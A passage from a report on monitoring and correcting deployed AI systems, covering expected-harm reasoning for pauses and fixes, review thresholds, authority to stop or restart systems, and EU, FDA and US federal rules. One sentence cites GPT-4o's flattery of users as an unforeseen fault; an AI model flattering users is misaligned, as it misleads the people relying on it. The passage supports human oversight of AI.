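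This does not refute Dolin and colleagues' case for formal tests. A valid test limits how often an alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, and anyone can check that it does. The 10% in the top row is much easier to dispute. If a manager who wanted to keep the system running argued it down to 5%, the chance of a fault after the same 15 errors would be only 14%, and carrying on would come out as the better choice. The record of past releases offers some protection against this. If 3 of the last 30 updates caused serious faults, 10% is a reasonable starting point, and staff can agree before the next update goes out to use that record.

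### Delay, irreversible harm and bad updates

A slow decision can cause a much larger loss than an unnecessary pause. If a committee meets once a month, a real fault could run for four weeks and cause a loss of 200 units, as much as 20 weeks of needless pausing. With a 25% chance of a fault, waiting another week for better evidence causes an average loss of 12.5 units, more than a week's pause. Staff can still gather evidence during a pause by running the system in a silent trial.

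The break-even chance also depends on how much of the harm staff can reverse. If the housing office could later reverse 60% of it by ranking applications again, the lasting harm would be 20 units a week, and a pause would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50%. Deaths can't be reversed, so the harm from them can't be reduced in this way. A small chance of a disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation, since a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm adds 20 units of expected harm, twice the harm from the pause.

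A pause can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital switches off a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, someone may die of a bleed that the tool would have found. People deciding whether to pause a system should weigh that harm, which is easy to forget because nobody can identify the patient.

Engineers may prefer to skip the pause and install a quick repair. Suppose they need a week to diagnose the fault properly but could install an untested update today. The update would remove the suspected fault, but with a 10% chance of causing a new one that is just as harmful and takes three weeks to find. Its expected harm is 0.10 × 150, or 15 units, compared with 10 for a week's pause and 12.5 for carrying on for the week. The update would have less expected harm than the pause only if its chance of causing a new fault were below about 7%. A rollback is often safer because staff already know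 how the old version behaves.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Staff could do a calculation like this each time, or they could agree beforehand on a number at which they will pause. The main argument for agreeing beforehand is that the number is then harder to explain away. The goals Amsterdam set before its pilot worked the same way. A fixed threshold also protects junior staff, who can stop a system at the agreed number without proving to a director that something is wrong.

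People can game a fixed threshold for review. Suppose a contract triggers a review if clinicians reject more than 10% of a tool's outputs, and they reject 12 of 100. If the vendor also runs the tool on 30 easy cases and clinicians accept all of those outputs, the rejection rate drops to 12 in 130, or 9.2%. No review takes place, although the tool is no better.

Thresholds also miss problems that nobody foresaw or measured, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Even for familiar problems, the right threshold is hard to choose. Davis and colleagues say that how to define clinically acceptable performance is still an open area of research. They add that errors matter most near the point where a decision changes. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, a model that estimates a 9% risk as 11% changes a patient's care. Estimating a 50% risk as 60% wouldn't change the patient's care, but a threshold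 based on average error would give that mistake more weight because it is larger.

How much discretion to allow depends on whether an organisation is more likely to excuse known problems or overlook new ones. Most organisations can probably do both, which favours a threshold that can require a response but not prevent one. The responsible person must act when a signal crosses the threshold, or write down why not, and staff may still act on other evidence when no signal crosses it. OpenAI's later release rules are similar in that they allow a tester's doubts to block an update with good metrics. The organisation can revise its thresholds on set dates but should not do so during an incident.

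A one-way threshold causes more unnecessary pauses. No trial has compared fixed thresholds with discretion in AI monitoring, so the arguments for either are based on reasoning and on incidents like these.

### Who has the authority to act

A threshold has no effect unless someone is authorised to act on it. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must assign that role explicitly, as Stanford's monitoring plans do.

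Who can authorise a step should depend on how easily the organisation can undo it. The engineer or clinician on duty should be able to pause a system alone, at night if necessary. Retraining needs the agreement of whoever is responsible for the model's performance. The body that approved the system's use, such as a school board or a city council, should decide on any change of policy. An engineer who discovers that debt collectors are using a housing ranking, for example, has no mandate to decide whether to allow it. Restarting a system should usually require more people's agreement than stopping it, because the person who wants it restarted may be under the most pressure to deliver.

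People also have to be able to take over from the AI system. Gaube and colleagues call this handover, and say it requires overseers to know enough about the current situation to take control safely. If housing officers have forgotten how to rank applications themselves, a week's pause could mean losing 40 units instead of 10, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fault were above 80%. An organisation that never practises working without its AI system may find the losses from switching it off too great to accept.

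### Checking that a fix worked

The most direct way to check a repair is to run the old and new versions on the cases that failed, and then on a sample of cases that did not, in case the repair has broken something else. This shows only that the fault is gone from those cases, so the signal in live use still has to return to normal.

One good week is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the error rate were still 8%, about 7% of weeks would have 10 errors or fewer in 200 cases, so a useless fix would sometimes look like a complete success. Two weeks with 20 errors or fewer in total would happen less than 2% of the time. Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. If the 15 errors that caused the alarm were bad luck, the next week would probably have about 10 whatever the engineers did. Installing the fix at a random half of the sites first lets them compare sites with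 and without it.

Users can help check a change if they know about it. Davis and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator that shows a banner after an update, warning users that predictions may look different and asking them to report concerns. They add that users sometimes notice a tool is failing before the monitoring software detects it.

After a policy change, reviewers need to check what people do. The housing office would have to look at its access logs to see whether the debt collectors had stopped opening the ranking, and ask whether anyone was sending them copies.

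### The European Union's AI Act

The law requires some organisations to monitor their AI systems, to act on what they find, or both. The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and medicine.

*Article 26* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Requiring suspension on reasonable suspicion fits the calculation above better than requiring proof first. However, the duty to suspend applies only to risks beyond what is reasonable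 and acceptable, so a hospital still has to judge whether a risk meets that threshold.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life by collecting and analysing data on its performance under a written plan. A separate provision, Article 20, sets out their general duty to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers must report these to the authorities within 15 days (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73*), or within 10 days if someone has died (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*). They can send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. A slow rise in false alarms would rarely count as a serious incident, so much of what monitoring detects falls outside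 this article.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 20 and 26 of the AI Act along with most other rules on high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

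Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, treats them as having applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. The practical effect is unclear because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and the Act generally exempts systems that reached the market before the new dates.

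The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that the final version had not appeared. The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

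The exemption for older systems ends if a provider significantly changes a system's design after the new dates, which gives providers a reason to avoid thorough redesigns. A company whose older hiring tool meets its specification but treats some applicants badly can make small corrections and stay outside the Act, but a thorough redesign would bring the tool under all of the Act's requirements. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that such a tool might stay outside it indefinitely. The Omnibus's stated reason for the exemption is to give providers enough time and clarify the rules for existing systems. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody redesigns them.

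### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device, including one that uses AI. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application.

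This works well for foreseeable corrections. A company could get approval in advance to retrain a model on images from new scanners, as long as the new version passes specified tests. The plan could not cover a new purpose for the device or a problem that nobody foresaw. The plans are voluntary, and having one does not by itself oblige a company to update a failing model. Other FDA rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can order a recall in serious cases.

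The main rule for the federal government's own use of AI is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite it as the source of continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and offer people a way to appeal. They must also have a plan for taking a poorly performing system out of use until they have fixed it.

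Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can grant one if a requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies have to publish compliance plans, yearly inventories of their AI systems and summaries of waivers. These documents show what an agency says it has done, but they are weak evidence of compliance in practice, because an agency can report that it monitors a system without disclosing what it found or whether anyone responded. A public list of the systems each agency had paused or discontinued, with the reasons, would be more informative.

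| Rule | Requires monitoring? | Requires action? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, by deployers | Yes: suspend use and notify when there is reason to suspect a risk | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Yes, by providers | No | Not postponed, but its practical reach is unclear |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Yes: report, investigate and correct after a serious incident | Not postponed, but its practical reach is unclear |
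| FDA change control plans | Only as the plan specifies | No: they permit agreed changes | Available and voluntary |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes: stop using systems that do not comply, unless an officer grants a waiver | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
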